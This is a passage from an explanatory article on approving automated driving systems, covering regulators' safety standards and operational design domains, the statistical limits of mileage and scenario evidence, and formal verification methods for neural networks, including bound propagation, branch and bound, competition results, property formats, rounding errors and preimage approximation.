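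The weakest part of this arrangement is the standard that all the evidence must meet, which is that an ADS be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Proposed guidance describes this as a general concept, and manufacturers are asked to explain how they determine and apply it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that nobody can currently quantify the comparison. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, also considers the standard insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance wants fewer requirements on companies' internal processes, but Consumer Reports wants independent experts to examine each safety case so that it doesn't become an "unreviewed self-attestation" by the manufacturer.

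In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. GlobalAutoRegs lists these mismatches among the matters for the second phase.

### The European Union's version

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Regulation 2022/1426. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The original text covered only three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport along a predefined route between fixed points, and automated parking in a predefined facility. Every operational design domain therefore includes geography from the start.

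The regulation's definition of an ODD includes limits of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. But entry 17.1.1 of the application form reads "Operational design domain/Boundary conditions" and has no list of attributes to fill in. In other entries, the manufacturer gives acceptance criteria, the choice of test scenarios, and the design measures for conditions that would exceed the ODD. The manufacturer must also state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks.

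The technical annex also requires the system to recognise the conditions and limits of its ODD, respond when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate when it will leave the ODD. These requirements go further than ISO 34503, but they still don't specify how accurately a car must measure visibility.

The European Commission divides scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Nominal scenarios are ordinary situations that a vehicle can foreseeably meet within its ODD. Critical scenarios include rare events and conditions that overwhelm the sensors, such as heavy rain or low sun shining into a camera. Failure scenarios involve a broken component. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle responds acceptably in each group, and the authority checks a selection.

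Much depends on how one reads "unreasonable risk". The regulation defines it as an overall level of risk that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. If "overall" means an average, good conditions can hide bad ones. Suppose that fog accounts for 1 percent of driving hours, that human drivers are equally safe in fog and in clear air, and that the ADS has 20 percent less risk than they do in clear air but ten times as much in fog. Relative to human drivers, its overall risk is

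$$0.99 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 10 = 0.892$$

The system would be about 11 percent safer than a human on average, but ten times as dangerous in a condition that its ODD explicitly allows. Because the definition refers to comparable "situations", an authority has some grounds to insist on a separate comparison for fog, but the definition doesn't plainly require one. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants the safety check to cover every condition in an ODD.

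### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. No federal safety rule specific to ADS was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, and federal regulators mainly act through investigations and recalls once vehicles are on the road. On 31 July 2026 the US agency began a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, testing methods and work zones. States set some requirements of their own. California, for example, has required companies that apply to deploy driverless cars to disclose the cars' ODD and certify that the cars can't drive autonomously outside it.

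The Alliance for Automotive Innovation thinks the UN approach would be hard to adopt in the US, because US law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms that a manufacturer can check for itself. The January 2026 draft of the GTR includes the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions", which doesn't meet that requirement. A speed limit in fog would come much closer, so a precise ODD could help both the UN and US systems here.

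Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties the authorisation of a self-driving feature to the locations and circumstances in which it can drive safely and legally, which are in effect its ODD. The government has planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

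### Scenario tests and the search for triggers

In a scenario test, engineers describe a situation with a few adjustable numbers and then vary them. For example, another car might cut in 25 metres ahead of the lane-keeping car while travelling 10 metres per second slower. The European Commission defines time to collision, for vehicles in line, as the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds, so here it is 2.5 seconds. The lane-keeping car takes one second to react and brakes at 5 m/s², as before, so the gap shrinks by 20 metres before it matches the other car's speed. It passes the test with 5 metres to spare.

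If the speed difference and the distance both double, to 20 metres per second and 50 metres, the time to collision is still 2.5 seconds, but the car needs 60 metres and hits the one in front. Someone who tested only the first combination and recorded "safe at 2.5 seconds" would be wrong.

Simple physics identifies the dangerous combinations between the tested ones for braking, but no such formula exists for a neural network that has to recognise the other car through fog and low sun. Five adjustable numbers with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, which is feasible to test in simulation but not on a track. Even if all of them pass, the network's behaviour between the grid points remains untested. Engineers could instead draw 100,000 scenarios at random. If none failed, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such scenarios would fail. This result applies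 to real driving only if scenarios are drawn in proportion to how often they occur on the road and the simulator's fog affects the camera as real fog does.

For this reason the UN rules require evidence that simulations are credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft requirements extend to the qualifications of individual staff and give no clear benchmark for sufficient validation. The second complaint seems stronger. It is reasonable to look closely at how people built the simulator, because a mistake in simulated fog would affect every foggy run in the same way. But neither a manufacturer nor an authority can tell from the rules when to stop testing.

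Engineers also have to decide which conditions to vary. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this under the name "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise although no component is broken. For example, a camera may work as designed but be unable to see a white lorry against a bright sky. A condition that sets off such a hazard is called a triggering condition. Engineers examine the known weaknesses of their sensors and algorithms, list conditions that might expose them, and test those conditions. If the remaining risk is too high, they improve the design or restrict its use, often by narrowing the ODD. They also explore new situations to find triggers that nobody had listed, because the aim is to reduce both known and unknown hazards.

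This search therefore helps to shape the ODD as well as to test it. For example, if the lane-keeping feature loses the markings when low sun shines along a wet road, the manufacturer could exclude that combination from the ODD, provided the car can detect it. The search can make it more plausible that few triggers remain, but it can't show that none do.

### Why distance alone is weak evidence

A company might point to the millions of kilometres its vehicles have driven without killing anyone. To see how much this establishes, take a target of one death per ten million hours of operation, which is an indicative figure in the EU regulation's technical annex. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below the target, the company needs enough hours to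 make this probability at most 5 percent when $\lambda$ equals the target:

$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-7}} \approx 30 \text{ million hours}$$

At an average of 50 km/h, 30 million hours of driving is 1.5 billion kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving 20 hours a day, would have to drive for just over four years without a death. If one death occurred, which could happen by chance even to a system that meets the target, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours.

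The evidence is weaker for individual conditions. If fog makes up 1 percent of those 30 million hours, the fleet has driven in fog for 300,000 hours. With no deaths in that time, it can show at the same confidence only that the death rate in fog is below one per 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the target. Showing that it meets the target in fog would take the same fleet about 410 years. Fog can also be light or dense, by day or by night, with or without rain, and each combination accounts for only some of the hours driven in fog.

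If the manufacturer retrains the network after two years, the kilometres from those two years were driven by a different network. The manufacturer can argue that the new version is similar enough for the old record to count, but its case for safety then depends largely on that argument. Distance driven is still valuable for discovering situations that nobody had imagined. It can't prove safety throughout an ODD, because it accumulates too slowly and is concentrated in the most common conditions.

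### Poor visibility on the road

In October 2024, US federal investigators opened a defect inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas. They had received reports of four crashes in which the company's Full Self-Driving software was on and the car had entered an area of reduced visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash, the car killed a pedestrian. The investigators aimed to assess whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

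Opening an inquiry doesn't establish a defect. Despite its name, the software was a driver-assistance system below Level 3, so the approval rules for an ADS would not have applied. Still, the inquiry concerned the difference between declaring a limit and enforcing it. Tesla's manuals warned that poor visibility could impair the system, but drivers had to judge when visibility was too poor. An ADS has to detect this itself, which is difficult in glare because the glare impairs the camera it needs to do so.

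Consumer Reports wants crash reports to record whether an ADS was outside its ODD, whether it had issued a takeover request or begun to stop, and how many miles the fleet had driven with the system on. A crash count means little without the mileage. By the reasoning in the previous calculation, the reports should also break down the mileage by condition, so that regulators can compare the number of crashes in fog with the miles driven in fog.

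### Does approval settle the question before release?

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that European approval leaves uncertainty about how an ADS will behave in the open world, because nobody can fully inspect or verify that behaviour in a laboratory. In his analysis, EU regulators have responded in three ways. They use ODDs to limit where the system drives, use scenarios to test its overall behaviour instead of the mechanisms of its components, and extend testing onto public roads and into the years after sale. This last step removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects in an experiment that never formally ends.

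Regulators argue for monitoring vehicles after they are sold because some risks can't be known in advance. Manufacturers update their software and extend their ODDs, and road conditions change, so an approval based only on evidence from before the sale would go out of date. Some hazards are also too rare to appear in any affordable test programme, as the calculation for fog shows. The UN rules therefore require continuous monitoring and a data recorder in each vehicle, according to UN News.

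Regulators can learn about a vehicle's safety before anyone dies. In a paper for the UN working group in October 2026, the European Commission tested warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 on a common measure of how well an indicator separates crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 1 would be perfect and 0.5 no better than chance. GlobalAutoRegs' summary lists tests on further data sets as future work. Close following distances are far more common than deaths, so data from a fleet could reveal a problem in fog within months. But such an indicator would miss a car that keeps a good distance from everything it detects and fails to detect a pedestrian.

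Eriksson's description is hard to dispute, and regulators largely accept it when they require monitoring. The disagreement is about how much uncertainty is tolerable at release. His point about components matters here because an authority that judges only overall behaviour has no particular reason to ask what the steering network does between two tested levels of fog, even though the network is a fixed mathematical function that engineers can examine before any car is sold. Japan has raised a related concern about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, because it is difficult to see how they reach a decision or to find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands has proposed managing AI mainly through companies' internal processes, which would avoid the need for product-specific AI tests. That would make approval easier to administer,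 but it would reveal nothing more about how the network behaves between the tested conditions.

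## How can a property be proved for every input in a region?

Several kinds of algorithms can prove how a trained network behaves on inputs that fall between the tested ones. They differ mainly in how much precision they give up for speed.

### The claim and the possible answers

A verification problem consists of a network $f$, an input region $X$ and a set $Y$ of safe outputs. The claim is

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

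For the simulated highway network with 7,056 inputs, $X$ might contain every image whose numbers each lie within 1/255 of the corresponding number in a given picture, and $Y$ every steering command within one degree of the command for that picture. If the camera records 256 levels of brightness, each number can be one level lower, unchanged or one level higher, so $X$ contains $3^{7{,}056}$ images, or about 10<sup>3,366</sup>. One proof covers all of these images, which are too many to test individually.

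All these images would look the same to a person. Fog changes distant parts of a scene by far more than one level, so the small box around a clear picture doesn't contain the same scene in fog.

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (an input in $X$ whose output is outside $Y$) or "unknown". In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) distinguish soundness from completeness. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, and a complete verifier never returns "unknown" if given enough time. A safety case needs a sound verifier, but an incomplete one can still be useful because it is often much faster.

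### Why each uncertain unit doubles the cases

Each unit in a network adds up the outputs of the previous layer, multiplied by weights, and adds a constant. It then usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common one in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A ReLU unit outputs its input $z$ unchanged if $z$ is positive and outputs 0 if $z$ is negative, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at zero. If $z$ never changes sign within the input region, only one of the lines applies and verification is easy. If $z$ can have either sign, the unit is uncertain, and an exact analysis has to consider both lines. A network with $k$ uncertain units has up to $2^k$ cases. For 300 units, that is $2^{300}$, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, although many combinations can't occur.

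A network with one input and two units is enough to show how the methods work:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2$$

The property to prove is that $f(x)$ never exceeds 1.2. This is true because $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. A graph of $f$ shows this clearly, but graphing doesn't work in 7,056 dimensions.

### Interval bounds

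The simplest form of bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value. Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 2, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at least $0 - 1 = -1$ and at most $2 - 0 = 2$. Because the upper bound exceeds 1.2, the result is "unknown".

The bound of 2 is far too high because it combines values that can't occur together. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 2 only when $x = 2$, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is 0 only when $x$ is at most 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that both units receive the same $x$.

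Cutting the region into ten pieces of width 0.2 solves the problem. For $x$ between 1 and 1.2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 1 and 1.2 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ lies between 0 and 0.2, so $f$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The same bounds on $f$ hold for the other four pieces above 1. On the five pieces below 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is zero and $f$ is at most 1. Since $f$ stays within the limit on every piece, the property holds on the whole region.

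The error in this example equals the width of a piece, so a limit of 1.01 would need 200 pieces. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing the range of each of five inputs into ten pieces makes 100,000 boxes, which a computer can handle, but halving the range of each of 7,056 inputs makes about 10<sup>2,124</sup> boxes.

### Linear relaxation

A better method uses bounds that depend on $x$ instead of plain numbers. Suppose that the input $h$ of an uncertain unit lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. Two straight lines then enclose the bent graph:

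$$\alpha h \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(h) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(h-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the bend and is valid for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Only uncertain units need this approximation.

In the example, $x$ is never negative, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is exactly $x$. The input of the other unit, $x - 1$, runs from −1 to 1. Its output is therefore at most $x/2$ and, with $\alpha = 1$, at least $x - 1$. Because $f$ subtracts this unit, the upper bound on $f$ uses the lower line, and the lower bound on $f$ uses the upper line:

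$$f(x) \le x - (x-1) = 1, \qquad f(x) \ge x - \frac{x}{2} = \frac{x}{2} \ge 0$$

The result is [0, 1], which is the exact range of $f$ and proves the property without any cutting. The result improves because the two copies of $x$ cancel in the upper bound.

With slope $\alpha$, the upper bound over the whole region is $2 - \alpha$. When $\alpha = 0$ the bound is 2, no better than plain intervals give, and only slopes of at least 0.8 prove the property. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, chooses slopes by a fixed rule. Its successor α-CROWN adjusts them repeatedly to tighten the final bound.

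In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes the lines for one layer into the next until it has bounded the output between two linear functions of the input. It can then find the upper function's largest value over a box by setting each input to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient. But each uncertain unit adds some slack to the bounds, and the slack accumulates from layer to layer.

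*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compares these choices on 40 problems about ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Interval bounds from a commercial library proved none of the properties. The team's own tool, also called NNV3, uses star sets, which record how quantities vary together by combining directions of variation with linear constraints. Its approximate version proved 19 properties, averaging less than a second per problem. The exact version proved only 17, because it reached the 15-minute time limit on another 17.

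### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem at a bend instead of cutting the input range into equal pieces. If the example used the poor slope $\alpha = 0$, splitting at $x = 1$ would prove the property with two pieces instead of ten equal ones. For $x \ge 1$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ outputs $x - 1$, so $f(x) = 1$. For $x < 1$, it outputs 0, so $f(x) = x$, which is less than 1.

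This strategy is known as branch and bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the standard procedure, which comes down to these steps:

1. Bound the output over the whole region, and stop if the bound proves the property.
2. Otherwise, choose an uncertain unit and create two subproblems, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is negative.
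3. Bound each subproblem, and split again wherever the bound still fails.
4. Declare the property proved when no open subproblem remains.

Most tools also test individual inputs during the search, because a single counterexample ends it. The method can be complete, since fixing every uncertain unit leaves a linear problem that a standard solver can solve exactly. The method usually needs to fix only some of these units.

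The order of splitting greatly affects running time. For small image classifiers, Ren and colleagues report trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems, depending on the network. They noticed that the bound nearly always improves from one split to the next along a branch. Their method therefore splits several units at once and skips most of the subproblems in between, which reduced average running time by 17 to 30 percent.

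### Exact solvers and the worst case

Another approach is to translate the whole network into constraints and ask a general-purpose solver for a counterexample. In mixed-integer programming, a variable $\delta$ that can only be 0 or 1 records which side of the bend a unit is on. If $z$ stands for the output of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ in the example, the constraints are

$$z \ge 0, \quad z \le \delta, \quad z \ge x-1, \quad z \le (x-1) + (1-\delta), \quad \delta \in \{0,1\}$$

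The solver looks for values with $x - z > 1.2$. If $\delta = 0$, then $z = 0$ and $x$ can be at most 1, so $x - z$ is at most 1. If $\delta = 1$, then $z = x - 1$ and $x - z$ is exactly 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, which proves the property.

Reluplex, an early verifier, belongs to a related family of methods called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logic with arithmetic. As Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain, Reluplex lets units temporarily violate the ReLU rule while it solves the linear part of the problem, then repairs those units one by one. It splits a unit into two cases only after repeated repairs have failed. Exact methods of both kinds can take exponential time in the worst case.

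A better algorithm is unlikely to remove that worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test problems that shows why. It turns 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, into questions about ReLU networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ outputs 1 exactly when that clause fails. For inputs between 0 and 1, the expression $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1, so it can exclude values in between. A network with one hidden layer can combine these expressions, and the clauses have a solution exactly when some input makes all of the expressions zero.

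A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Verifying ReLU networks is thus NP-hard. This result concerns the worst case, though, and is little help in predicting how long a particular steering network will take to verify. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 of the 3-SAT networks, which had up to 100 inputs.

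### How large a network can current tools handle?

The 2026 competition took place in July, with 13 tools. Its regular track contained 3,373 problems on 467 networks. Time limits typically ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes per problem. Each tool ran on a rented cloud machine, usually with one graphics processor.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses similar linear bounds but never branches, produced only 544 proofs. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI programming agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems solved.

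The overall percentage hides large differences between types of network. The parameters in this table are the numbers that training adjusts:

| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advice | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, larger photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
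| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,300 | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the winner proved every property about it. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, and such a small region leaves few units uncertain. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, but they contain attention, which multiplies quantities together and is harder to enclose between straight lines.

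The traffic-sign result is the most discouraging one for driving, because the tools found counterexamples in all 36 problems they solved and proved no properties. These networks restrict weights and signals to +1 and −1, so they need little computing power to run in a car but are apparently easy to fool.

The shares would also differ for a random selection of networks. For CIFAR-100, the organisers of the problem set removed images that simple linear bounds could handle, which makes the result look worse. But researchers trained many of the networks with verification in mind, which makes proofs easier to find.

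Training of that kind reduces accuracy. One network in the competition classifies 83.5 percent of the pictures in a ten-class test correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66 percent correct and stable when every pixel may change by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network classifies only 57 percent correctly, with proofs for 35 percent. A carmaker would be unlikely to accept a perception network that misclassifies four pictures in ten, even with proofs for a third of its decisions.

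### The gap to networks in cars

Carmakers seldom publish the size of the networks in their vehicles, but NVIDIA's open driving model, Alpamayo 1, has about 10 billion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as VGG-16 and 2,600 times as many as the largest CIFAR-100 network in the table. NVIDIA intends developers to use it to train smaller networks for the vehicle itself, so the networks on the road may be closer in size to these two.

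The inputs differ too, since an 8-megapixel camera delivers about 25 million numbers per picture before any shrinking, and a car may have several cameras. Many recent driving networks are transformers, but the competition's vision transformers are small, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60 percent of pictures correctly. Tumlin and colleagues state that NNV3 can't yet handle attention. Today's tools seem able to verify a small steering network with 7,056 inputs, at least over modest regions, but not a robotaxi's complete perception system.

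For networks that are too large for such a proof, NNV3 offers a statistical mode. Tumlin and colleagues tried it on three properties of a compact object detector, sampling 9,230 inputs per property, and each property took about two minutes. With 99.9 percent confidence, a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9 percent chance of producing an output inside the computed set. This is useful evidence, but it isn't a proof for every input. A network that steers five times a second processes 1,000 images in 200 seconds, so the guarantee would still permit an average of one output outside the set in that time. The guarantee also depends on the sampled images following the same distribution as those the network would receive on the road.

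### What exactly does the proof refer to?

A verifier reads the network from one file and the property from another. Most researchers store networks in a format called ONNX and write properties in VNN-LIB. In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, apart from a line that gives the version, the query for the worked example would look like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
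(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.2))
```

The last line describes a violation because the verifier searches for a counterexample. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. If an engineer wrote `<` by mistake, the verifier would search for an output below 1.2 and quickly find one.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 of the standard had no precise grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants of it. It also had no agreed mathematical meaning and no way to state which kind of number the verifier should use. Version 2.0, which Matthew Daggitt announced on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025, supplies all three. Roy and colleagues wrote the standard in Agda, a program that checks mathematical definitions and proofs, to make sure its parts are consistent.

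The new version also allows a query to use two copies of a network. This is useful for a property such as "steering in fog stays within one degree of steering in clear air". The steering angle for a fixed clear image is a constant, but if the clear image can vary as well, the query has to compare two outputs of the same network.

ONNX itself still has no formal definition of what each operation computes, a weakness that the standard cannot fix. A working group began writing a definition for part of the format in 2024, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

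### Rounding errors

Mathematical proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. On the piece from 1.4 to 1.6 in the worked example, the interval bound is $1.6 - (1.4 - 1)$, which is exactly 1.2. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gives 1.2000000000000002, so a simple program would fail to prove a true property. That error is harmless, but rounding in the other direction could make the program accept a false property.

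The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(1 + 100{,}000{,}000) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0, while $1 + (100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000)$ gives 1. The two expressions are equal in exact arithmetic, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic can't show which result the car's computer will produce.

Many verifiers still treat the network's arithmetic as exact. VNN-LIB 2.0 permits this if the query declares its numbers as `real`, as the example above does. According to Roy and colleagues, anyone who writes `real` explicitly accepts that the result may be unsound for the network as it runs in practice. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

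The competition results contain a likely case of this problem. On 50 questions about an adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one supposed counterexample must therefore concern a property that α,β-CROWN reported as proved, yet none of the tools lost points. The rules allow this when a counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, so the answer probably depends on rounding. A manufacturer could avoid such disputes by proving a slightly stricter limit than it needs, such as 1.19 instead of 1.2.

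To save time and energy, engineers often compress a network by storing each weight in only 8 bits, which changes the weights slightly. NNV3 can account for these changes in its proofs. In one test with rounding errors of that size in a single layer, it proved that 69 of 100 handwritten digits kept their classification, while an earlier method proved this for 13. NNV3 doesn't yet model the integer arithmetic that compressed networks use.

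### Bugs in verifiers, and proofs that others can check

A sound algorithm can still have an unsound implementation. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but several tools still made mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck had none, although an AI agent wrote it.

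False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the small vision transformers, the tool ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties, compared with 123 for the winner. That problem set already excluded most images for which its designers could find a counterexample, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets. Its perfect score may be correct, but a safety case shouldn't rest on a proof accepted only because no tool found a counterexample.

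A verifier could instead output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the worked example, the proof could consist of the slope $\alpha = 1$ and the calculation $x - (x - 1) = 1$. The checker would confirm that the slope lies between 0 and 1 and that the arithmetic is right. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the slope, so the checker would reject a false proof caused by a bug in the search.

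Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, and the developers of VNN-LIB have received proposals for a standard format. The proofs can be long. If every split creates two subproblems, a tree of 2,535 subproblems ends in 1,268 branches, and each branch needs its own argument. The checker must also interpret the network file and its arithmetic the same way the car's computer does.

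## How is the safe part of an input space found?

The verifiers in the previous section need someone to choose a region first. An engineer can't tell from a counterexample whether the network fails in a tiny corner of that region or across half of it. Another kind of algorithm starts from the acceptable outputs and computes which inputs lead to them. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the two approaches forward and backward analysis.

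Backward analysis suits the way manufacturers set ODD limits. The maker of the lane-keeping feature would rather learn how thick the fog can get before the steering goes wrong than guess a minimum visibility of 150 metres and have a verifier accept or reject it.

### The preimage and two ways to approximate it

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps to them. For a network $f$, a starting region $X$ and a set $Y$ of safe outputs, it is

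$$f_X^{-1}(Y) = \{\, x \in X : f(x) \in Y \,\}$$

The worked function from the previous section, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ on the range from 0 to 2, rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Suppose the safe limit is now 0.6 instead of 1.2. A verifier would reject the whole range, perhaps with $x = 1$ as its counterexample. The preimage is more informative because it identifies exactly where the function is safe, which is on [0, 0.6], or 30 percent of the range.

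Exact preimages are rarely practical to compute. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, tried an exact method on a network with 2 inputs and 20 hidden units, which assigns a position to one of four parking spaces. The method took 53 minutes on average. It divides the input space into pieces on which the network is linear, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units.

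Practical tools therefore approximate the preimage from inside or outside. An under-approximation lies entirely within the preimage, so every point in it is safe, but it may leave out some safe points. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage and possibly some unsafe points.

A claim of safety needs an under-approximation of the safe region, because an over-approximation can include unsafe inputs. For example, the lower bound $f(x) \ge x/2$ from the previous section implies that any safe $x$ satisfies $x/2 \le 0.6$, so all safe inputs lie in [0, 1.2]. This interval is a valid over-approximation, but half of it is unsafe, including $x = 1$.

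An over-approximation of the dangerous inputs contains every input that leads to a dangerous output, so every input outside it is safe.

### Safe polytopes from linear bounds

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, built safe regions from the linear bounds that verifiers already compute. In the worked example, the upper bound with slope $a$ is

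$$f(x) \le x - a(x-1)$$

Wherever the right-hand side is at most 0.6, $f(x)$ must be too. For $a$ below 1, this gives

$$x \le \frac{0.6 - a}{1 - a}$$

With $a = 0.2$, the proved region is [0, 0.5], which covers 25 percent of the range and 83 percent of the exact safe set. When researchers report coverage, they usually mean the share of the exact safe set.

With a slope of $a = 0$ the method finds the whole safe set, but with $a = 1$ it finds nothing because the bound equals 1 everywhere. For the earlier limit of 1.2, $a = 1$ was the better choice because it gave the lowest maximum over the whole range. A tool that looks for safe regions therefore has to tune its slopes to maximize the size of the region it finds instead of minimizing the worst-case bound.

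With many inputs, each linear bound cuts the input space along a flat surface. The part of the starting box on the safe side of all these surfaces is a polytope. PREMAP, the successor to the 2023 algorithm, works as follows:

1. Compute linear bounds over the starting box and tune their slopes to make the safe polytope as large as possible.
2. Compare the polytope with the exact preimage on random samples to estimate how much it misses.
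3. Take the piece of the box where it misses most and split it in two, either at the middle of one input's range or at the bend of one hidden unit.
4. Compute a new polytope in each half, and repeat until the coverage reaches a target or a limit on the number of rounds.

Splitting the worked example at $x = 1$ gives the exact answer immediately, since $f$ is linear on each side. In general, the result is a set of non-overlapping polytopes. An engineer can stop the process at any time and still have a valid result.

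PREMAP guarantees that every input in these polytopes satisfies the property, provided that the bounds are sound. The random samples affect only the choice of splits and slopes, so an unlucky sample makes the region smaller but not unsafe. The reported coverage is less certain, because computing a polytope's exact volume takes a lot of computation and the algorithm estimates it by sampling instead. A figure such as "90 percent covered" therefore has a margin of error. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) added confidence intervals for this reason. With 2,000 samples, the 90 percent confidence interval was less than one percentage point wide on most of the paper's tasks.

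### Enclosing the dangerous inputs

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, an algorithm that approximates a preimage by enclosing it. For each of several directions in the input space, INVPROP computes a limit that no input in the preimage can cross.

In the worked example, the dangerous inputs are those with $f(x) > 0.6$. To find how small such an input can be, INVPROP uses the output condition itself. For a dangerous input, $0.6 - f(x)$ is negative, so adding any positive multiple $\gamma$ of it to $x$ makes the total smaller. The linear upper bound on $f$ then gives

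$$x \;\ge\; x + \gamma\,(0.6 - f(x)) \;\ge\; x + \gamma\,\bigl(0.6 - x + a(x-1)\bigr)$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and $a = 0$, the right-hand side is 0.6 for every $x$. Every input below 0.6 is safe, so the enclosure is [0.6, 2].

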